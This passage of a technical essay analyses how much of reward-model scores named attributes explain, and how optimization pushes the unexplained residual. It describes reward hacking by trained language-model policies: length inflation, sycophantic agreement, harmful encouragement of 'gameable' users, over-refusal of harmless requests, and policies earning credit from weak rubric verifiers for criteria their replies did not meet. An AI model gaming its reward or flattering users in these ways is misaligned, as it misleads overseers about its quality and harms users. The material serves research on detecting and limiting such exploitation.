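| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
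| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The last column averages 67%. Dividing the average gains instead gives more weight to datasets where the reward model did well. The features did worst on one of these datasets, HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices about helpful and harmless replies.

The range from 30% to 93% matters much more than the choice between 65% and 67%. A few simple features predict votes on Chatbot Arena almost as well as a reward model does, but they miss most of what the reward model captures on HH-RLHF.

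Most of the missing signal is lost before the features are put into words. A regression on all 1,536 embedding numbers recovered only 77% of the reward model's gain on average, so roughly 23 of the 33 missing points were already missing at that stage, and the reduction to 32 features lost the other 10. Increasing the number of features to 128 didn't raise the AUC. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from whether a reply is correct for its prompt, which is hard to capture from the reply alone. On HH-RLHF, adding interactions between the prompt and reply embeddings raised the embedding AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers had tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the 67% applies to more subjective conversations.

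Both percentages describe features that an autoencoder found separately for each dataset, not a list of attributes that people chose in advance. The features were named afterwards. The regression used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Across seven datasets, the descriptions correlated with those values at only 0.33 on average, and about 20 of the 32 in each dataset passed the significance test. Someone who scored replies using only the descriptions would probably predict choices less well.

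The weights also differed between datasets, and some changed sign. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. One list with one set of weights would do worse across all five datasets.

On the other hand, an earlier version of the project, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that just 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that embeddings could predict.

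Any particular short list can still be incomplete. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. For each of five datasets, they put the ten strongest features from each method into the same regression. Of the 50 features from each method, 34 of theirs and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI still predicted choices significantly, so each method had found something useful that the other's top ten lacked.

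The share explained also depends on what people ask. *VibeCheck* (2024) used a language model to find stylistic differences in Chatbot Arena contests between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. These differences predicted votes best for writing prompts, where style often matters more. Logical rigour had very little effect on those votes.

### Lists that people chose in advance

A list written by people can do much better than the HH-RLHF figure suggests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of that dataset on 23 features. One feature was whether a reply was more truthful than the other, and another was whether it was more assertive. Each feature φᵢ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if neither did. The researchers then fitted

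P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

They used Bayesian logistic regression, starting from the assumption that each weight α was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. But the weights add up, so five features of that strength favouring the same reply would give it a σ(1.2), or 77%, probability of winning.

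The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. Relative to the 50% expected by chance, the regression gained 21.3 percentage points, or about 97% of the reward model's gain of about 22.

The list recovered 97%, while machine-found features recovered 30% on HH-RLHF, probably mainly because the two studies measured attributes differently. GPT-4 could judge properties like truthfulness, whereas the autoencoder had only embeddings of the replies. The samples also differ, since Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness choices and Movva and colleagues filtered out objective questions. The two reward models used for comparison seem about equally good. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, an accuracy of 72% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8, close to the 0.789 in Movva and colleagues' test. By the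 same conversion, the machine-found features would be right only about 56% of the time.

This result is good evidence in favor of attribute lists, because on this dataset 23 attributes that researchers thought of in advance predicted choices almost as well as a large reward model. But the 72% is what one reward model achieved, not a measured noise ceiling, so a better model might find more signal that the list misses. Some of the list's success may also come from scorer error. If GPT-4's truthfulness scores reflected its overall preference for a reply, the "truthful" feature would predict choices for reasons other than truthfulness.

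A single name can also cover properties that should be kept separate. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The data also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. "Matches the user's beliefs" therefore covered both flattery and justified agreement. The regression could predict well without distinguishing them, but a developer deciding what to reward would need to distinguish them.

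*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* used a similar design with a slightly longer list. Its dataset records how well Chatbot Arena replies satisfy 29 predefined properties, and Bayesian logistic regression estimates how much weight each one carries in people's choices. The same analysis can be applied to a language model's choices to compare what sways people with what sways models. The weights show which of the listed properties matter most, but not how much the list leaves out.

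### Five ratings and six reward models

Human choices are only an indirect guide to what a reward model scores highly. *Poolwise* provides a more direct test, although its main subject is how to select training data. It regressed the scores of six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the five human ratings in the HelpSteer datasets: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The study then measured how much of the variation in the scores the ratings explained.

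Two versions of Skywork-Reward and the Tulu 3 reward model learned from pairwise choices. The other three models, ArmoRM, URM and DPA, learned from attribute ratings, and the study used only their helpfulness scores. The replies came from the validation sets of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts, two replies per prompt) and the original HelpSteer (378 prompts, four replies per prompt).

Scores can vary in two ways. Two replies to the same question may get different scores, and replies to one question may score higher on average than replies to another. *Poolwise* separates these into within-prompt and between-prompt variance:

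| Dataset | Within-prompt variance explained | Between-prompt variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.31 to 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| HelpSteer | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.46 |

The within-prompt figures matter more for the argument about exploitation, because a policy chooses among replies to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry training also does not constrain each prompt's average score, so it isn't surprising that the ratings explain little of the between-prompt variance in some models.

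On HelpSteer2, the five ratings leave 58% to 69% of the within-prompt variance unexplained. If the explained and unexplained parts were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the weighted ratings and the reward model would score the same reply higher in about 69% to 72% of pairs.

On the original HelpSteer, the five human ratings explain more of the score when a model was trained on HelpSteer ratings. They account for 46% of the within-prompt variance in ArmoRM's helpfulness score and 43% in DPA's, compared with 23% to 27% for the three models that learned from pairwise choices. On HelpSteer2 this advantage disappears, with ArmoRM at 35%, DPA at 31%, and the two Skywork models at 38% and 39%. Even for helpfulness scores from models trained on helpfulness ratings, the five ratings leave more than half of the within-prompt variance unexplained.

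Part of the gap here is noise, mainly in the human ratings. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. When *Poolwise* reworded the prompts of HelpSteer2, the scores of the models it tested had a reliability between 0.95 and 0.99. The human helpfulness ratings, each an average over three people, had a reliability of about 0.73.

Noise in a rating reduces how much variance it can explain. For a single rating, dividing the explained variance by the rating's reliability corrects for this, which would raise 0.31 to 0.42 and 0.42 to 0.58. The correction is only rough for five overlapping ratings, some much less reliable than others, but it suggests that even perfectly measured ratings would leave around two fifths or more of the variance unexplained.

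The remainder isn't all reward for unnamed attributes. The list had only five ratings, and a longer one might include safety or formatting. Some of the remainder may be effects that a weighted sum can't express, and the reward model may detect mistakes that the annotators missed. Length is unlikely to be the main explanation, because verbosity was already one of the five ratings and reply length alone explained at most 12% of the within-prompt variance on HelpSteer.

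The list includes a helpfulness rating, which is close to an overall verdict and so can reflect many unnamed reasons for liking a reply. A list limited to specific attributes would probably explain less.

High accuracy on human choices also doesn't guarantee that an attribute list explains most of the reward score. A reward model can predict choices as well as the list does and still give extra points for a turn of phrase that almost never decides a choice. Those points would hardly affect measured accuracy, but they would matter in training. Unlike random variation in a person's choices, the unexplained part of a reward score is repeatable, so a policy can learn to raise it.

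The main results differ in who chose the attributes as well as in what they measure:

| Study | List | Who chose it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 21 categories of reasons | GPT-4o wrote and grouped them; researchers kept the common ones | Coverage of GPT-4o's reasons | Over 89% |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 features per dataset | An autoencoder found them; a language model named them | Coverage of annotators' explanations | 60.4%, against 33.3% for random features |
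| Movva and colleagues | The same kind of features | As above | Recovered signal | 67% on average; 30% to 93% by dataset |
| Sharma and colleagues | 23 features | Researchers, in advance | Accuracy on human choices | 71.3%, against about 72% for a reward model |
| Prolific | Length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and judged quality | Researchers, in advance | Accuracy on human choices | About 66% |
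| *Poolwise* | Five human ratings | Designers of the HelpSteer datasets, in advance | Explained within-prompt variance of reward scores | 31% to 42% on HelpSteer2; 23% to 46% on HelpSteer |

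## What optimization does with the part the list leaves unexplained

If reward scores behave simply, a short calculation shows how much optimization raises the part of the score explained by the named attributes and the part left unexplained. The result is also a useful benchmark for spotting cases where scores don't behave simply.

### How selection divides the gain

Call the named part s, so that s = w·a and r = s + u. Consider all the replies that the starting model might write to one prompt, and measure r from its average in standard deviations, which gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that s and u vary independently and that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If u has variance v, then s has variance 1 − v. Someone who knows only a reply's total score would estimate its residual as

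E[u | r] = v·r,

because the covariance of u with r is v and the variance of r is 1. Best-of-n sampling looks only at r, so this estimate also holds for the reply it selects. If the highest of n scores averages m, the selected reply has an average residual of v·m and an average named part of (1 − v)·m.

Suppose a list explains 80% of the variance in a score, and the other 20% is unexplained. The highest of 256 scores averages about 2.82, so best-of-256 raises the explained part s by about 2.26 and the unexplained part u by about 0.56. The standard deviation of u is √0.2, or about 0.447, so u rises by about 1.26 of its own standard deviations. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state the same rule for a true reward plus independent noise, with the gain divided between them in proportion to their variances.

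Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty splits the gain in the same way at its optimum. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Since exp(r/λ) = exp(s/λ)·exp(u/λ) and the two parts are independent, the multiplication acts on each part separately. Multiplying a normal distribution of variance v by exp(u/λ) shifts its mean by v/λ and leaves its variance unchanged. So u rises by v/λ, s rises by (1 − v)/λ, and the KL divergence is 1/(2λ²). With λ = 1/3, the reward rises by 3, of which 2.4 is named and 0.6 is residual, at a divergence of 4.5. Best-of-256 has nearly the same divergence, 4.55, and gains slightly less reward.

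A small residual therefore doesn't dominate by itself. Under these assumptions, a fifth of the variance gets a fifth of the gain, however hard the optimization. But a rise of 1.26 standard deviations still puts the average selected reply above about 90% of the starting replies on u, and readers would notice the difference if u mostly reflects a calm tone. The residual can also be larger. The five human ratings in *Poolwise* left around two fifths or more of the variance unexplained even after a correction for noise, and a residual of two fifths would account for about 1.13 of the 2.82 gain.

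Independence is a strong assumption, but a regression partly secures it, because its residual is uncorrelated with the fitted part on the replies used for the fit. On other replies the two may be correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out this case for normal distributions. In the notation used here, if s and u have covariance c, the residual's share of the gain is

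(Var(u) + c) / (Var(s) + Var(u) + 2c).

If the explained part has a variance of 0.8 and the residual has a variance of 0.2, a covariance of 0.1 between them raises the residual's share from 20% to 25%, and a covariance of −0.1 lowers it to 12.5%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as the threshold rises, the correlation between a measure and its goal among the replies above it shrinks to zero, even while the average goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In the 80/20 example, the correlation between s and r is 0.89 over all starting replies but only 0.47 among those that score above 3. The list would explain 80% of the variance in the whole set and 22% in the top set, although the reward is the same. A poor fit on heavily optimized replies is therefore weak evidence that the list was poor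 to begin with.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how well such a simple picture describes real reward models. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of people, label up to 300,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used each smaller model to choose among as many as 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and K is the KL divergence. A second limit grows with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs. The highest true reward that each model reached followed √(log M) closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). They conclude that reward optimization resembles picking from a series of independent normal draws.

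For their smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. They also approximated the KL-regularized optimum by reweighting replies they had sampled instead of training a policy. Given their results, the normal model is a reasonable starting point, but they did not test how the gain divides between named and unnamed properties.

The proportional rule fails in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, who also used a large reward model in place of people and optimized against smaller models trained on its choices. Under the rule, the true reward should rise whenever the learned reward does. With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the true reward rose at first, then fell as optimization continued.

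### When the residual takes more than its share

A more general formula shows what can go wrong. As the penalty λ weakens, 1/λ grows, and at the optimum the average residual rises at the rate

dE[u] / d(1/λ) = Cov(u, r),

where the covariance is over the replies that the current policy writes. If s and u are independent, this is simply the current variance of u. Normal distributions are special because the reweighting never changes their variance, so the shares measured at the start remain correct. With other distributions, the shares can change as training proceeds.

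Rare traits that earn a lot of reward are a simple example. Suppose 1% of the starting model's replies contain a certain reassuring phrase, the phrase adds 2 points of reward, and the rest of the reward is normally distributed and independent of it. The phrase accounts for only 4% of the variance in r, so an attribute list that left out only this phrase would still explain 96% of the variance on those replies. With λ = 1/3, however, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e⁶, or about 400, and it ends up in 80% of replies. It then accounts for about 1.6 of the 4.5 points of reward gained, or 35%.

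#### Heavier tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the extreme version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target there are policies with an average reward above it and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and it requires no independence assumption.

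To prove it, Kwa and colleagues build a policy that very occasionally writes a reply with a very high score. Suppose one in a billion replies from the starting policy scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such replies 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the starting policy, raises the average reward by at least about 10 at a divergence of only 0.15. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the one-in-a-billion reply would score only about 6, and the same policy would gain 0.06.

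The theorem applies here if we treat u as the error and s as the thing we care about. If u makes the reward heavy-tailed and s is light-tailed, a policy can earn unlimited reward while its named scores stay where they were. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together under a fixed penalty. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

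They also prove a reassuring result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward measures it exactly except between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, and its tails are light. Yet as the threshold for selection rises, nearly all the selected replies have true values between −1 and 1 and large errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of that range, but either way selection stops improving the replies.

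Dependence between the error and the true value can also make selection harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed a case where large errors tend to occur with low true values, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so how the error and the true value vary together can matter as much as how heavy the tails are.

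To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, with each of two open reward models. They also scored 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B with the larger one, Starling 7B. Most of the distributions looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy doesn't write random tokens. A search for high-scoring sequences found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33. Using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was useless as an exploit. These results are decent evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, but they are little evidence about rare traits of moderate value, like the reassuring phrase, which don't require a heavy tail.

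#### Named scores that reach their maximum

Attribute scores usually have a ceiling, and some start near it, as coherence did in HelpSteer2. We can illustrate the effect of a ceiling by replacing the normal s in the 80/20 example with a single yes-or-no score worth 1.8 points, which half of the starting replies earn. This score has a variance of 0.81, so the residual still accounts for about 20% of the total variance.

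At λ = 1/3, almost every reply earns the 1.8 points. The named part has risen by 0.89 and the residual by 0.6, which is 40% of the total gain. At λ = 1/10, the named part has risen only about 0.01 more, but the residual's total rise has reached 2.0, which is 69% of the total gain. Once every reply has the top named score, any further increase in reward must come from u. A report on such a policy could accurately show excellent scores for every listed attribute while training was changing only unlisted ones.

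#### Residual changes that cost the policy little

A KL penalty depends on how much probabilities change, which has little to do with how much the change matters to the reader. If 20% of replies already contain a stock phrase, making every reply contain it requires a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.6, regardless of how long the replies are. Making the model always give a correct diagnosis that it now gives once in 10,000 replies requires 9.2. Gao and colleagues similarly note that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

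Training by trial and error may strengthen this tendency, since a habit like a warm opening can earn reward on nearly every prompt, while accuracy requires different knowledge each time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some supporting evidence. It covers methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse. This could be because the policies shifted to other simple features, but the result doesn't identify any.

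#### Replies unlike those used to fit the list

A list can fit the starting model's replies well but fail on replies that this model almost never writes. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars are meant to keep traffic moving. Average speed is a sensible reward because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic and gave the cars stuck on the ramps extremely long commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving could not have revealed the problem.

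The paper proves a limit on how much damage this can do. Let ρ be the correlation between the true reward and the reward used in training, measured on the base policy's behaviour. The theorem holds for any true reward, so s can take that role:

Δs/σₛ ≥ (1/ρ) · [Δr/σᵣ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Here Δ is the change from the base policy, and σₛ and σᵣ are standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio of new to old probability over the trained policy's replies, minus 1. The theorem assumes that the correlation is positive and that the trained policy writes only replies the base policy could write. It does not require independence or a particular shape for the distributions.

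In the 80/20 example, where ρ is 0.89, the theorem guarantees some improvement in the named scores until the reward has risen by about 1.6 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 1.3. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly. When the reward has risen by 3 standard deviations, it guarantees only that s has not fallen by more than 42 of its own. Under the normal model, s has risen by 2.7, but that figure depends on assumptions about replies that the base policy rarely writes. A list that explains 80% of the variance therefore guarantees very little on its own once training has moved the policy far.

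The bound also suggests penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence. When training makes a reply much more likely, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. The paper tested both penalties on a language model trained with a small reward model, using a large reward model as the true reward. Without any penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, it rose to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ², so having some penalty mattered much more than which one was used.

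### Splitting a trained policy's gain

After training, we can measure the split directly instead of predicting it:

1. Collect replies from the starting model, score them with the reward model and the attribute scorers, and fit the weights w to differences between replies to the same prompt.
2. Have the trained policy answer the same prompts, and score its replies in the same way.
3. For each attribute, multiply the change in its average score by its weight. The sum is the named gain.
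4. Subtract the named gain from the total gain in reward. What is left is the change in the residual.

In this invented example, the attributes have scores from 0 to 4:

| Part of the reward | Weight | Average before | Average after | Contribution to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| Clarity | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| All named attributes | | | | 0.82 |
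| Residual | | | | 0.58 |
| Total reward | | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

The residual accounts for 0.58 of the 1.40 points, or 41%. If the list explained 80% of the variance among the starting replies, the normal model would predict only 0.28 from the residual. The extra 0.30 is a reason to look for a rare trait, an attribute at its ceiling, or a new kind of reply.

The table can overstate the named gains because it counts scorer error as part of them. It can also understate them, because random noise in the attribute scores tends to shrink the fitted weights, which moves real named gains into the residual. When two attributes overlap heavily, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, their combined contribution is more trustworthy than either one alone. To help check the named rows, people could rate a sample of replies from before and after training without knowing which model wrote each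 one.

#### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made an early split of this kind with a single attribute, length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack), and conversation (RLCD). Each task had its own reward model. Training lengthened the replies on all three tasks, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

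They sorted the replies by length into groups spanning 20 tokens instead of fitting a weight for length. Within each group, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences, weighting each by the number of replies in its group. This average is the reward gain at a given length. The rest of the gain came from the policy's shift toward longer replies.

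| Task | Total gain in reward | Gain at a given length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

Singhal and colleagues attribute 70–90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD to length shifts. The WebGPT figure in the table is higher, at 98%, but it depends on few direct comparisons because the replies before and after training overlapped so little in length. The team therefore repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, and length then explained about 85% of the improvement on WebGPT and 81% on RLCD.

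That gain counts as named because the attribute list includes length. If it didn't, nearly all of the gain would have fallen in the residual, unless other attributes happened to track length. But the method also counts anything that changes along with length, such as additional facts, as part of length's effect. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the WebGPT preference data by length, which cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13. The model's accuracy on human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is hardly better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little else useful from that dataset.

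They also trained policies with a reward based on length alone. Language models acting as judges preferred these policies' replies to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary training. The judges may favour long replies, but that can't fully explain the results, since picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model also gave longer text but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else that the judges favoured, even though the reward measured only length.

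These results come from small models and reward models from 2023. In the more recent models that *Poolwise* examined, length explained little of the variance between replies to the same prompt. Holding an attribute fixed and measuring the remaining gain works equally well for attributes other than length.

#### Harmful advice in three environments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, users discuss problems such as a temptation to drink. In Action Advice, they ask a general chatbot about harmful things they haven't tried before, such as smoking to lose weight. In Political QA, they ask for the model's political opinions. Another language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Half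 the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement or agreement that would be bad for them.

The researchers then took 15,636 replies to gameable users and asked how much of the reward a single named attribute explained. The attribute was a harmfulness score from a separate language model, defined for Political QA as agreement with the user's ideology. They also tried adding nine features of the text, including warnings, refusals, questions and length:

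| Environment | Variance explained by harmfulness alone | With text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Political QA | 0.652 | 0.698 |
| Action Advice | 0.291 | 0.477 |
| Therapy Talk | 0.054 | 0.241 |

The same kind of score accounts for most of the reward in one environment and almost none of it in another. Some of the added features had unsurprising effects, such as cautious wording, which lowered the reward in all three environments. Asking the user questions raised the reward in the two advice environments. Words like "however" raised it in Political QA, although the researchers had expected them to lower it. They noticed that many replies first mentioned the opposing view and then explained why the user's view was right. The researchers chose several features after reading replies whose rewards the harmfulness score failed to predict, so they also extended a list by examining what it left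 unexplained.

Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the models may have written safer replies in Therapy Talk, leaving little variation in harmfulness. The figure of 0.054 therefore doesn't show that harm raised the reward only slightly there. If harmfulness had varied only a quarter as much in Political QA, with the same reward per unit of harm, it would have explained about 10% of the variance in reward instead of 65%. The regression also pools replies from all 11 models, so it shows which properties went with high reward, not which ones training increased.

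The training results depended heavily on the policy itself. Larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones in Therapy Talk, but more in the other two environments. In Therapy Talk, some models reached high rewards with quite safe replies, while others reached them through harmful ones. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful there as the smallest chat models, unlike chat models of the same size. These outcomes were hard to predict from the models' starting replies. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no measurable tendency to exploit gameable users for the first half of its training, then became more exploitative than two smaller models, a change that a list fitted only at the start would have missed.

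### Reconstructing the reward without a fixed list

All of these splits require somebody to choose the attributes first. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, work backwards from what training changed. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/λ). Rearranging this gives

r(x, y) = λ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt,

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. If training made a reply ten times as likely as another, relative to where they started, its reward must have been higher by λ log 10. IR3 needs only samples from both models. It shows a network one reply from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and trains it to pick out the first. The network's score for a reply then serves as the reconstructed reward.

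Next, a sparse autoencoder breaks the network's last internal layer into features, as Movva and colleagues did with differences between replies. Because the network's final step is a weighted sum, the reconstructed reward is also a sum of contributions from these features, apart from the autoencoder's error. GPT-4o then describes the important features.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs. ArmoRM was the hardest to reconstruct. The researchers also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new policies won 46–49% of the time against the originals, where 50% would mean an even match. The reconstruction therefore captures most of what training did to the policies,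 though with a correlation of 0.81 it could still miss a rewarded habit.

IR3 found 22 features associated with overlong replies in a policy known to write them. The features fell into groups such as restating points, adding needless caveats and padding with lists. These are more specific than "length", and they suggest different remedies. IR3 also found 19 features in a policy that refused too often, including stock refusals and hedging. Penalizing such features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

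Many different rewards can produce the same policy, so a feature in IR3's reconstruction need not correspond to anything in the original reward model. The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum, so an accidental change during training would look like a rewarded one. The most important limitation for unnamed rewards is that IR3 decides which features are faults by comparing their contributions on about 100 to 500 replies that people have already identified as reward hacking. A bad habit that nobody has recognized could appear among the reconstructed features, but IR3 would have no examples to flag it with.

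## Training on a rubric that is the whole reward

Developers can eliminate the residual by rewarding the policy only for meeting a rubric's criteria. Training can still go wrong if the scorer credits replies for criteria they don't meet, or if meeting the criteria makes replies worse on a quality the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, keeping another 1,391 and 2,201 for testing. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics that language models wrote. In a sample of 500 prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, a rubric had 26 criteria on average. Their reward for a reply is

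R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here gₖ is 1 if the verifier judges that criterion k holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe what a reply should do, and Σ₋ sums over criteria with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid. All the weights in these datasets were positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight belonging to criteria the verifier judged the reply to meet. The policy's input included the prompt but not the rubric.

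Each domain had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the replies for evaluation only. On replies from the original model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

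### Credit for criteria that replies did not meet

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

E(t) = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and J is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two of the judges reject doesn't count, which keeps the estimate low.

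| Domain | Exploitation rate, weak verifier | Exploitation rate, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because real improvement slows, even if the policy gets no better at fooling the verifier. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong, a rate of 39%. If later checkpoints bring another 39 wrong credits but only 21 correct ones, the rate rises to 65%. This happened to some extent in the medical run with the weak verifier. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. The policy kept most of its real improvement, but its later gains in reward were mostly spurious.

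Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.316 at step 450. The exploitation rate also climbed by about 25 points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes dropping random criteria during training, reports the same divergence between scores in the newer Qwen3 models. An 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training verifier climbed to 72%.

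Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the verifiers wrongly credited, had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake in a sentence, and sorted the descriptions into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the verifier credited a compound requirement when the reply met only part of it. In the feverish baby example, it would credit "asks the baby's age and whether the baby is feeding" to a reply that asks only about age.

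In another 34.6%, the verifier counted something the reply only implied as if it were stated. For example, a criterion might require an explanation of why young babies need urgent care, and the verifier would credit a reply that recommends urgent care without giving a reason.

The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the reply addressed the right topic but did not make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a medical example in which the rubric required the model to ask for the patient's location, but the reply only said that guidelines differ between regions.

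The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Clearer instructions may not help much, because the prompt had already told both verifiers to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

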